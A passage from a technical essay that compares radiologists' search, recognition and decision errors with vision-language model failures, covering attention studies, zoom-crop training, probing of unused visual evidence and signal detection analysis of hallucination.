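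There is little direct evidence on how feedback affects search errors. In a Dutch study, readers received individual feedback using images from 140 patients, 56 of whom had a nodule confirmed by CT, and it didn't make the computer marks more effective. But those readers were judging marks that already supplied the locations. A proper test would give one group only right-or-wrong feedback and another group the location of each missed nodule, then track both groups' eyes on new images to see whether fewer nodules went unfixated.

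Right-or-wrong feedback could still have some effect over a long series of cases. If a reader habitually neglects one part of the lung but sometimes looks there without being told to, the readings in which they looked there would more often be right, and the habit might gradually shift. Nodules would have to appear there often enough for the difference to be noticeable.

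## Search errors in a model: attending to the wrong part of the image

A radiologist who never looks at part of a film gets very little information from that part. A vision-language model receives all the visual tokens together, so it can't skip part of an image in quite this way. Still, "search" could mean three different things in a model.

When a model misses a traffic light in an image, the search error could involve attention, resolution or zooming. The language model may put little weight on the visual tokens that contain the light while writing its answer. Software also usually shrinks a large image to fit a limit on the number of visual tokens, which may leave the light only a few pixels wide. Some models can zoom by writing the coordinates of a box, receiving an enlarged crop of that part of the image, and answering from both the crop and the original.

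Zooming is the closest of these to moving one's eyes, since it gives the model a new, finer encoding of a region. Attention can only change how much of the existing encoding reaches the answer. In the standard design, the encoder processes the image without the question, so its vectors for the traffic light are the same whether the question is about the light or the cars.

### Do models attend to the right region?

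Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, measured attention in four older open multimodal large language models (MLLMs, here synonymous with vision-language models), including LLaVA-1.5. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and marked the box containing the answer in each image.

Their measure starts from $A_i(m, q)$, the attention that image patch $i$ receives when the model is about to begin its answer to question $q$. Some patches attract a lot of attention whatever the question is. To remove this effect, they divide by the attention that the same patch receives under a generic instruction $q'$, "Write a general description of the image":

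$$R_i = \frac{A_i(m, q)}{A_i(m, q')}$$

The attention ratio compares the total inside the answer's box $B$ with the average total over all boxes $B'$ of the same size in the image:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} R_i}{\mathrm{mean}_{B'} \sum_{i \in B'} R_i}$$

A ratio of 1 means the box with the answer gets no more attention than any other box. The ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all four models, and it was similarly high for right and wrong answers. If the wrong answers had mostly come from attending to the wrong place, the ratio should have been lower for them. But the ratio is an average over thousands of questions, so the models may still have attended to the wrong place in some of them.

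*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, on puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding, models could locate the relevant region but didn't reason reliably about it. However, the paper also lists misallocated attention among the causes of error.

Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They used part of GQA, a set of questions about objects in everyday scenes. For each token that the model generates, they take the average attention $a$ on a visual token of the target and the average $v$ on a visual token anywhere in the image, both in the last layer, and combine them into a score:

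$$R_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\left(\log \frac{a}{v}\right)\right)$$

(The original adds a tiny constant to $a$ and $v$ for numerical stability.) The score is 0.5 when the target gets average attention. Ou and colleagues found that attention to the targets was low in every model they tested, and that within a model family, models with higher attention to the targets were more accurate.

The two studies may disagree partly because they normalize attention differently. In a made-up example, suppose the traffic light covers four visual tokens, each with a weight of 0.0004 when the question is about the light and 0.0001 under the generic instruction. The average visual token gets 0.0005, because a few background tokens receive much of the attention whatever the question. If attention elsewhere hardly depends on the question, the attention ratio is about 4, which suggests that the model attends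 to the right part of the image, but $a/v$ is 0.8 and the score is 0.39, which suggest that it doesn't.

Whether a model appears to have attended to the wrong part of an image also depends on which layer is examined. *ConFoThinking* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool on V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in large images. In cases where the model wrote a box that barely overlapped the true one and then answered wrongly, attention in the middle layers was more concentrated on the true region than on the model's own box. In the late layers, it was more concentrated on the model's box.

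The drift in the late layers may not cause the wrong box. The attention measure includes attention from text the model has already generated, so the late layers may only reflect a location the model has already selected.

Relying on a single layer is also unreliable, because the layer with the most attention on the true region varies between samples. On another dataset, Wu, Xue and colleagues found that the most common peak layer, layer 22 of 36, was the peak in only 19.3% of samples. Attention was also more concentrated when they measured it from a short description of what to look for than from the question itself.

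The datasets differ as well. TextVQA questions are about written text, which may be easier to pick out than one object among many in a GQA scene. Finally, whereas Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues compare right and wrong answers from the same model, Ou and colleagues compare whole models, which differ in many ways besides attention. So a model could favor the right region in its middle layers on most questions, whether or not it answers them correctly, and a better model could still favor it more. I see no contradiction between the two results, but neither shows whether more attention to the right region would have changed a wrong answer.

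### Raising and lowering attention

To test that, researchers have to change only the attention. Ou and colleagues reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the answer-relevant region on 100 GQA questions. Accuracy was 14% with normal attention, 11% with the weights halved, 10% with the weights cut to a tenth, and 3% with the weights set to zero. So most of the right answers depended on attention to that region. But the model had only 14 right answers with normal attention, and the experiment doesn't directly show why the other 86 were wrong.

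We need the reverse experiment for those. Wu, Yu and Latecki (*InCue*, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to a window around the true region and tested the model on V\*. They added a constant to the attention scores of the tokens in the window, which gave the model no new visual information. Adding $\log 2$, for example, doubles a token's weight relative to the unchanged tokens.

| Limit on visual tokens | Normal accuracy | Gain from raised attention |
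|---|---|---|
| 576 | 62.8% | 2.6 points |
| 1,024 | 70.7% | 6.3 points |
| 2,048 | 68.6% | 5.8 points |
| 16,384 | 79.1% | 4.2 points |

The gains equal 7% to 22% of the model's errors. This is a rough lower bound on the share that increasing attention could fix, since a different strength or choice of layers might fix more. Still, it suggests that attention was the obstacle for some errors and that most had another or an additional cause.

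Wu, Yu and Latecki also show experimentally that it matters where attention is added. They steered attention to the true box by slightly adjusting the visual tokens, which raised accuracy from 61.3% to about 66% with 576 tokens. When they scrambled the target's positions, accuracy went back to roughly 61%.

The paper's method, InCue, estimates the right region without being given the box. It combines the model's attention with a measure of how strongly each visual token affects the model's uncertainty, then steers attention to where both are high. With 576 tokens, it reached 64.4% accuracy. Masking the tokens that overlap the true box then cut accuracy to 37.7%, while masking the same number of tokens elsewhere left it unchanged, so the model was using the evidence in the box. With 2,048 tokens, the steering corrected 65 wrong answers but made 30 right ones wrong across the stored results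 from the paper's benchmarks.

Wu, Yu and Latecki give examples of three situations in which more attention to the target doesn't correct the answer. When the target is extremely small, its visual tokens may have already lost the detail. In other cases, what the model has learned from text overrides the image, so it answers as though fire hydrants must be red and tablecloths white. And sometimes the model starts out so confident in a wrong answer that the right one becomes more likely but still doesn't overtake it. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how common each situation is. But in all of them, an error of recognition or decision remains after the attention is fixed.

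In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) added the same constant to the attention scores of every visual token in the later half of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's layers, without training the model. Accuracy at counting holes in a picture of a frozen lake rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, and accuracy on three other visual tasks rose by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Adding the constant to the text tokens' scores instead lowered hole-counting accuracy to 23.3%.

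Their constant shifts attention from the text to the image as a whole, without favoring any part of the image. The gains are therefore evidence that the model was underusing the image, not that it was searching in the wrong place. They chose this intervention because reinforcement learning in game-like environments had shifted attention in the same direction. That earlier shift was small, from 0.340 to 0.358 on a scale where 1 is the attention on an average token, so it may not account for much of what the model learned.

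### What an enlarged crop adds

Attention can't restore detail that the visual tokens don't contain, and small targets are harder for models. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA. It answered 50.7% of questions correctly when the box around the answer took up at least 5% of the image, and 39.4% when the box took up less than 0.5%. When they also gave the model an enlarged crop around the box, accuracy on the small targets rose to 70.0%. They conclude that the model had trouble perceiving the details rather than locating them.

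If a crop helps, the model may not have lacked the necessary pixels, because a crop also removes the background and spreads the region over more visual tokens. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the most severe condition, the model first received an image with about one-seventeenth of the original's pixels. At that reduction, the junction photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels would shrink to roughly 270 by 200 and produce about 70 visual tokens instead of 1,200. A traffic light 28 pixels wide would be 7 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of one token.

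Ge and colleagues then took the questions that the model got wrong from the shrunken image but right from a full-resolution crop of the true region. For each question, they looked for the simplest remedy that also corrected the answer. As a control, they applied every remedy to a random region of the same size.

Giving the model the region's existing visual tokens again fixed only 4–19% of these failures. Enlarging the pixels the model had already received fixed 47–73%, compared with 1–3% for a random region. Enlargement adds no information about the scene; it only lets the encoder spread the same blurry pixels over more tokens. When Ge and colleagues allowed any degree of enlargement, 68–94% of the failures could be fixed without new pixels. Objects typically had to be 6 to 12 times larger on each side. Text was more likely to need the original pixels, presumably because blurred letters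 are hard to tell apart.

Wu, Yu and Latecki found a similar result with different settings. Cropping the shrunken image gave a median of 85% of the improvement from cropping the original.

Most of these failures fall between the human categories. The encoder received the pixels, but the model couldn't use them at that scale. If the model can zoom, it makes sense to call this a search error, because the model didn't take a closer look that would have helped. If it can't zoom, more searching wouldn't have helped, and the failure belongs with missing evidence.

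Everything above assumes the model is given the right region. When Ge and colleagues let the models choose their own boxes from the most heavily shrunken images, the boxes covered the target for only 19–62% of questions. With those boxes, 33–78% of the failures that a correct crop would have fixed stayed wrong under every remedy. Choosing where to zoom is therefore a serious separate problem, at least for models that start from a very coarse view.

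### Training a model to choose the crop

A preference pair doesn't normally contain attention weights, so it doesn't show which pattern of attention was better. (Developers can reward attention separately, as Ou and colleagues do.) But the model writes a crop's coordinates as ordinary output tokens, so DPO can train it to prefer a box around the traffic light to a box around the cars, just as it can train it to prefer "red" to "green".

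Chen, Luo and Li (2025), in *VisRL*, trained several models this way. They began with SFT on 30,000 examples with marked boxes, mainly to teach the models the format. They then used questions and answers without marked boxes. For each question, the model proposed pairs of boxes and answered from each crop. If two boxes were too similar, a random box elsewhere in the image replaced one of them.

The pre-SFT model then scored both the boxes and the answers. Chen and colleagues made a preference pair only when one attempt scored well on both and another scored badly on both. They trained first on the boxes alone, then on boxes and answers together. The table gives averages over 11 datasets. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half the area the two cover together.

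| Stage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no crop | 64.0% | 44.4% | – |
| After SFT, with crop | 73.0% | 53.8% | 37.4% |
| After box preferences | 76.3% | 56.8% | 41.0% |
| After box and answer preferences | 79.6% | 60.5% | 43.7% |

The largest gain came with SFT and cropping. Training on preferences over boxes alone then improved both the boxes and the answers, which is direct evidence that preference optimization can reduce search errors of this kind. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary DPO on the answers, without cropping, and its accuracy rose only from 64.0% to 65.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using box preferences instead of answer preferences, because the answer-only model also lacked SFT on boxes and cropping.

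A better test of what answers can teach about location is to compare the training pairs with the true boxes, as Chen and colleagues did. When both boxes and answers were scored, the preferred box was correct and the rejected one wrong in 64.6% of pairs. Without the box scores, this fell to 31.0%, and the preference was reversed in 10.0% of pairs. A model can answer correctly from a bad crop because it still has the full image and can also guess, so a correct answer does not show that the model chose the right box.

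Training on box preferences may not improve how well the model locates things internally. In the failures that Wu, Xue and colleagues studied, the middle layers favored the true region even though the model wrote the wrong coordinates, so the training may mostly fix how the model writes coordinates. If so, this would fit the hypothesis that preference optimization changes which output the model selects. But when the output is a box, selecting a different one changes what the encoder receives next, so the model can recognize things it had missed even if the encoder is unchanged.

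Many recent zooming models use reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. According to *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026), Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 combine it with SFT, and DeepEyes uses it alone. The reward doesn't have to include a labeled box around the correct region. *CropVLM* (2025) trains a small model to propose crops and rewards it according to how accurately a second model answers with them. Right-or-wrong feedback on answers can improve cropping if better crops lead to right answers often enough.

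The results can be very good on small, clearly defined targets. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 93.2% on V\* with its own bounding boxes and 93.7% with the correct ones, so better boxes could hardly have raised its score. Liu and colleagues used verifiable rewards to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write code that crops, rotates or otherwise processes an image. On their own test of this skill, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 13.0 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from operations such as rotation, which have little to do with search.

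A model can become more accurate after such training without learning to zoom in on better places. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested models with and without the zoom tool and found that most of the improvement remained without it. The training had made zooming less harmful but had added little to what zooming could fix. *ViRA* (2026) cites several other audits in which the returned crops often mattered little. The box accuracy in VisRL is therefore more convincing evidence of better search than the answer accuracy, though more than half of LLaVA's boxes were still wrong after both rounds of preference training.

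## Recognition and decision errors in a model: missing evidence and unused evidence

A model may wrongly answer "green" even when it attends to the traffic light at a resolution that shows it clearly. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), which begins with the same traffic-light example, calls an error a representation failure when the model's internal vectors lack the evidence for the right answer, and a utilization failure when the evidence is there but doesn't determine the answer.

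The wrong answer looks the same either way, so researchers test for the evidence with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's vectors while the model itself stays frozen. For the traffic light, they could run the model on a thousand street photographs, save the vector $h$ at one layer and position each time, and fit

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\,(Wh + b)_y$$

where $W$ has one row of weights for each color and $b$ one constant for each. If the probe names the color of the light in new photographs much more often than chance, the vectors contain information about it. The researchers then turn to the photographs on which the model answered wrongly. If the probe still reads "red" there, the error looks like a utilization failure. If it can't, the error looks like a representation failure. Probes make mistakes in both directions, though, so neither inference is safe on its own.

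### How many errors involve unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the color, material or shape of one object in a crowded everyday photograph. They drew on 6,074 photographs, and each prompt listed the allowed answers (11 colors, 15 materials or 5 shapes). LLaVA answered 39.2% of the questions wrongly. The quantity they wanted was the share of errors in which the evidence was present,

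$$\mu = P(\phi = 1 \mid \text{error})$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the model's representation contains enough evidence for the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can observe $\phi$, so they replaced it with the verdict $M$ of a probe and counted:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{errors in which the probe detects evidence for the right answer}}{\text{all errors}}$$

Their probe, VELens, applies the component that the language model uses to score candidate next words to the vector of each visual token at each layer. This ranks the vocabulary by how well each word fits that part of the image. The score for "red" at one token is the share of competing color words that rank below it, so if "red" outranks eight of the ten other colors, the score is 0.8. VELens averages these scores over the tokens inside the object's box to get one number per layer. A logistic regression, trained on human annotations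 of which attributes each object has and lacks, then turns these numbers into a yes or a no.

A second probe tests whether the model has located the object, and an error counts as a utilization failure only if both probes give a positive result. The best combination of the two probes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. In both models the visual tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so the attribute probe can't pick up hints from the question's wording, though it can still pick them up from the rest of the photograph.

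The probes detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

To allow for the probes' own mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues worked out bounds on the true share. They made the evidence harder to see by adding noise to the object's pixels, and easier to see by blurring everything else, and measured how the probe's verdicts changed. The lower bound comes from the noisy images. In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors. The probe detects evidence in 80 of them and misses it in 20. With noise on the object, it misses the evidence in 50 of the 100. Now assume that when the original representation really lacks the evidence, the probe says "no evidence" at least as often as it does on the noisy images, that is, at least half the time. If 50 errors lacked the evidence, the probe should have said "no evidence" in at least 25, but it did so in only 20.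 The most that fits is 40. At least 60 of the 100 errors must then be utilization failures:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(M = 0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M_- = 0 \mid \text{error})} = 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.50} = 0.60$$

Here $M_-$ is the probe's classification of the noisy image. On the real data, the lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound is derived the same way from the images with blurred backgrounds. Blurring raised LLaVA's detection only slightly, to 88.8%, so its upper bound is roughly 95% or above and rules out very little.

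The lower bound depends entirely on the assumption. Suppose that in the invented example the probe wrongly detects evidence in 70% of the cases that lack it. Then up to 67 errors could lack the evidence, and the bound falls from 60% to 33%. This could happen if the probe infers color from the kind of object. The vectors for a clear picture of a fire engine might contain no trace of its color but enough information to identify it as a fire engine, which the probe could learn to associate with red. Noise on the object makes the fire engine harder to recognize, so the noisy images may understate how often the probe makes this mistake.

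VELens also scores each color separately, so it can give a positive result for both "red", the right answer, and "green", the model's answer, in the same photograph. A positive result for the right answer therefore doesn't mean that it had stronger support than the model's answer.

Some of the answers counted as errors may not be mistakes. The researchers merged the annotators' descriptions to get short lists of options, and among the shapes "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that calls an octagonal road sign round is therefore counted as wrong, though "round" is arguably the best answer on the list.

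The most convincing support for the distinction comes from an experiment in which Veikherman and colleagues raised the model's attention to the object's box in every layer, multiplying the weight of each token inside by about 7.4 relative to the rest. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had detected evidence and 12% of the others. If the probe results were meaningless, the two rates should have been about equal. But three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so too little attention to the object does not explain most of the model's failures to use that evidence. The same change also turned 4.74% of the right answers into wrong ones.

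The estimates cover three simple attributes and two models with 7 billion parameters. Veikherman and colleagues note that counting or judging which of two cars is larger would need a different probe, because the evidence isn't all inside one box. I expect the share of utilization failures to vary a lot between tasks, so the 84.4% figure shouldn't be generalized to all errors.

### How a probe can mislead

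A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself from vectors that merely differ from one another. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which no representation could contain in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

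$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe predicts the color of traffic lights with 95% accuracy and reproduces random labels with 90%, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence that the model encodes the color. Simple probes usually have higher selectivity. VELens gives its classifier one number per layer instead of thousands, so the classifier has little capacity to learn the task by itself.

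Even a selective probe can rely on something that only correlates with the answer. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) used probes to try to read the color of node A from the vectors of a model given a small network diagram. In a pilot, probes reached near-perfect accuracy at some image patches by reporting whatever color was in the patch, whether or not it belonged to node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the correct output was "absent".

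Depth is prone to the same problem, because objects lower in a picture tend to be closer. *CueClash* (2026) reports that a probe predicted the depth of objects from the vectors entering Qwen3-VL's language model with an $R^2$ of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). For comparison, it also gives the same probe only each object's exact measurements in the picture. Only the accuracy that the vectors add beyond those measurements would be evidence that the model represents depth itself.

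A more serious problem is that the probe may read an expectation that the model has without the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B could tell if one object was above or below another. The model was right 59% of the time, although a probe on the vector at the answering position could read the right direction with 94% accuracy. Amplifying that signal inside the model, without any training, raised accuracy to 79%. But with a blank gray image in place of the photograph, the model scored 60%, and amplification raised this by 19 points, almost the same gain as with the photograph. The model's answers to this question didn't depend on the image, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that amplification fixed a utilization failure.

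Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe had read a habit of answering "above". That habit alone can't explain the probe's 94% accuracy, because "above" was correct for only 31% of the questions. The probe may have picked up the names of the objects, since a lamp is usually above a table. It may also have picked up visual evidence that the model didn't use. Running the same probe on the gray images would help distinguish these explanations.

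Like a successful probe, a failed one is inconclusive, because a different probe may find the information in the same vectors. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) placed a small colored shape among 10 to 50 distractors and tried to read its color and shape from a frozen vision encoder. They counted a success only if the probe was right on both an image and an edited version with a different target. A probe on the average of all patch vectors succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, with chance at 2.8%. A probe that learned which patches to weight succeeded 93.5% of the time on the same vectors.

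The average fails for a simple reason. If changing the target changes $M$ of the $N$ patch vectors, by $\Delta\bar x$ on average, then the overall mean changes by only

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta\bar x$$

If a traffic light covers 4 of 1,200 vectors, averaging them all shrinks a difference in the light to one three-hundredth of its original size, where it is hidden by variation in the rest of the scene. On real photographs with two animals or objects of the same kind, the selective probe named both colors correctly in 17% of pairs and the averaged one in about 4%. Even a probe given the true box was correct for only 33%. Either the color was missing from many of the vectors in the box, or this probe also failed to read it.

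The VELens probe reads color from tokens inside the object's box, but Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found in *Where To Look?* that the visual tokens with the most influence on an answer often lie outside the target region. VELens may therefore miss evidence that the model uses, or find evidence that it doesn't use.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the vectors and check whether the answer changes. Yoshida and colleagues took the image positions where their probe worked in Qwen3-VL-8B, replaced the vectors there with an average vector, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. Near the end of the encoder, accuracy on the shape of a node fell by 55.7 points more than with random positions, so the model had clearly been using that information. For the direction of an arrow, the difference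 was at most about two points. The model's accuracy on arrows was only 53.9%, with chance at 50%, so replacing the vectors could hardly lower it. The method works best on questions the model can already answer, so it revealed very little about the failures it was meant to explain.

### Where the evidence gets lost

Charts allow a cleaner test because the right answer is exact and the researcher controls everything in the image. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) gave three models scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, each at a whole-number position on a small grid. All three models could count a single point, but none could count 16. Yet a probe recovered the points' coordinates from every model's vision encoder with 100% accuracy.

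Within the language model, probe accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered. In Llama 3.2, it rose from layer to layer but stayed below the encoder's level. In InternVL3, it remained fairly high. InternVL3 was also the only one of the three that could list the coordinates almost perfectly for plots with many points, while the other two fell to 20% on the more complex plots. With only three models, this match between probe accuracy and task performance could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with LLaVA-OneVision and Llama 3.2 losing the coordinates somewhere between the encoder and the answer.

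When Tartaglini and colleagues supplied the correct coordinates as text, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision became substantially better at tasks such as finding the distance between two points, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. The same help made all the models worse at spotting correlations and clusters among up to 128 points, presumably because a long list of numbers is harder to use than the picture. Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples also helped, but the best model reached only 85.9%, up from 67.1%. Tartaglini and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, though better training might still overcome it. A drop in a linear probe's accuracy can also mean that the language model has converted the coordinates into a form the probe can't read.

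In the network diagrams, the evidence about arrows was weak from the start. Yoshida and colleagues describe arrow direction as readable in Qwen3-VL, but they counted any accuracy above chance as readable and used the best result from many image positions, which favors the probe. Accuracy for relations between nodes stayed near chance throughout the encoder. For most properties, accuracy then rose sharply in the language model, at the words in the question that name the nodes. The model may gather the relevant information only once the question has identified the nodes. If so, a probe on the encoder alone would understate what the whole model can extract.

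A similar gap appears with three-dimensional scenes. *CueClash* found that depth was readable from the language model's input, but much of it was missing from the maps the models drew of the scenes. The two probed models are small (4 and 8 billion parameters), and the larger commercial models in the study are closed, so outsiders cannot run the same test on them.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether six models react when the part of an image that a question asks about is blurred. It used 83 cases selected because the blurring hardly changed the output of Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe on each model's encoder could tell the blurred image from the original with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79, but the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of the same cases. Subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy gives a gap of 0.66 to 0.71.

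That gap is smaller than it sounds, because a probe that guesses would be right half the time. A model whose encoder registered nothing and whose answers never changed would already show a gap of 0.5. Zhang also picked the cases because the output of at least one of the models didn't react. And the probe detects blurring, which is different from detecting the color of a light. The result shows that detectable changes in the encoder's output can leave the answer unchanged, but not that the encoder had the information needed for a better answer. Many of the unchanged answers were already right. On one benchmark of object questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth of cases where it was least sensitive.

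Sometimes the visual evidence gets much further, reaching the vector from which the model produces its answer, but an expectation overrides it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses images that contradict a familiar count, such as an animal drawn with an extra leg. It follows the vector at the end of the prompt, which produces the answer, through every layer of the language model. When Qwen models gave the familiar number, a probe on that vector had first favored the true number in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one, before favoring the familiar number in later layers. These percentages count only layers at which the probe was over 90% accurate on other examples.

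Follow-up questions can also locate a failure, as probes do. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, used them to test four models on questions that need outside knowledge. For example, if a model gives the wrong native region for a pale tussock moth, they ask whether the insect in the picture is a pale tussock moth, then repeat the question with three wrong names. If the model says yes to the right name and no to the others, they conclude that it recognizes the moth. They then put the name into the original question. If the model now answers correctly, it had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. If it still fails, it probably never stored the fact.

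Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model answers, then chose a remedy for each predicted outcome, such as repairing the image or supplying the name. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points, which suggests the categories are useful. They call the categories operational and don't claim to have found the cause of each error. For example, a model could well answer yes to "pale tussock moth" without having retrieved the name when it first processed the picture.

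### Why unused evidence isn't a decision error

Representation failures and utilization failures in a model don't necessarily correspond to a radiologist's recognition errors and decision errors. A radiologist makes a decision error only by examining a nodule and dismissing it, and a probe doesn't show that the model did anything similar with the evidence it failed to use. More than three quarters of LLaVA's errors on colors, materials and shapes are utilization failures. Training on preferred and rejected answers would look like the obvious remedy if these errors were wrong decisions about evidence the model had examined.

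When a reader misses a nodule on a film, a colleague can usually find it afterward, even if the first reader never looked there. This shows that the film contained the evidence, but not what the first reader did with it. Similarly, a probe can find evidence that the model didn't use, because the researchers trained the probe for this one question and chose where to apply it.

Evidence that is present in the encoder but never reaches the layers that produce the answer, like the chart coordinates in LLaVA-OneVision, is hard to classify as a recognition or a decision error. The encoder represents the coordinates perfectly, but the part of the model that chooses the answer may never have received them in a usable form. Of the two human categories, recognition fits better. A nodule that falls on a radiologist's retina for 300 milliseconds also leaves a signal in the visual system, and missing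 it counts as a recognition error because the signal didn't lead to anything the radiologist could act on.

Whether such a failure counts as one of representation or utilization depends on where the researcher places the probe. A probe on the encoder finds the coordinates, which suggests a utilization failure. VELens reads the visual tokens inside the language model, so the same error would count as a representation failure if the coordinates were no longer readable there. The projector between the encoder and the language model can have a large effect. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, training only the projector more than doubled accuracy on a matching task.

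Evidence can also appear too late for the model to use. Veikherman and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-VL the evidence for color becomes much easier to read near the last layers. When Yoshida and colleagues replaced visual vectors in a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B, performance on questions about node shape fell by 52.0 points at the first layer of the language model, 10.4 in the middle and zero near the end, where the model had already taken what it would use from the image. If Qwen2.5-VL works the same way, some of the color evidence that VELens finds may appear in the visual tokens too late to affect the answer. The color may also have been there earlier in a form that VELens can't read, since vectors near the last layer look more like words. Vo and colleagues cite two studies of a similar delay, in which models recognize a person or place in a picture too late to recall facts about it.

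The category of utilization failures therefore includes several things that a radiologist would separate:

| How far the evidence gets | Example | Closest human error |
|---|---|---|
| Not into the encoder's output | A light too small for the encoder to resolve | Search if a closer look would have helped, otherwise recognition |
| Into the encoder, but not readably into the language model | Chart coordinates in LLaVA-OneVision | Recognition |
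| Into the visual tokens, but not to the answering position | Probably many of the errors that VELens flags | Search if the model attended elsewhere, otherwise recognition |
| To the answering position, where an expectation overrides it | The true count in the images with a familiar count | Decision |
| Into the answer, but with the wrong sign | Front and back in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None |

The third row includes search errors because Veikherman and colleagues corrected a quarter of the errors with detected evidence by directing the model's attention to the right region. Those errors look more like the mistakes of a radiologist who was looking elsewhere than of one who looked at the right region and decided wrongly.

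The last row comes from Liao and colleagues. On whether one object was in front of or behind another, a probe was right 77% of the time, but the model was right only 31% of the time, well below chance. The model's accuracy rose to 45% when a gray image replaced the photograph. "Unused" is therefore the wrong word for this evidence, because the model used the photograph and would have done better without it. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the capable models they tested. A radiologist who reliably mistook nodules for normal tissue and normal tissue for nodules would also be hard to place in any of the three categories.

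Only the fourth row comes close to a decision error, and the evidence for it is narrower than the estimates from VELens. The 49.8% and 62.5% are shares of the answers that followed a familiar count, in images built to provoke that mistake, so they don't measure how common such overruling is among ordinary errors. To measure that, researchers would have to track the support for the right answer and for the model's wrong answer at the answering position, on ordinary photographs, and use blank images to check that both kinds of support come from the picture.

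## Better perception or a stricter criterion for answering

After preference training, a vision-language model may name fewer objects that aren't in the picture. This could be because it has become better at telling which objects are present, or because it now needs stronger evidence before it mentions an object. Both changes lower a hallucination score, but the second also makes the model leave out more of what is in the picture.

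Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether there is a traffic light in each of many photographs. The hit rate $H$ is the share of "yes" answers for photographs with a light, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of "yes" answers for photographs without one. In the standard version of the theory, each photograph gives the observer some amount of evidence for a light. These amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of photograph, and the observer answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe the observer:

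$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two curves. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and it is positive for an observer who leans toward "no". (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, as Wolfe points out. From here on it means $d'$.)

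In a made-up example, a model starts with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.40, and training then changes it in one of two ways. The accuracy column assumes equal numbers of photographs with and without a light.

| | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% |
| Stricter criterion | 0.65 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 70.5% |
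| Higher sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.55 | −0.07 | 78% |

False alarms fall by 16 points whether the model perceives better or adopts a stricter criterion for answering. With the stricter criterion, hits also fall by 15 points, and the model is no better at telling the two kinds of photograph apart. A benchmark that counts only false alarms would give the two trained models the same score.

### Rare targets and the human criterion

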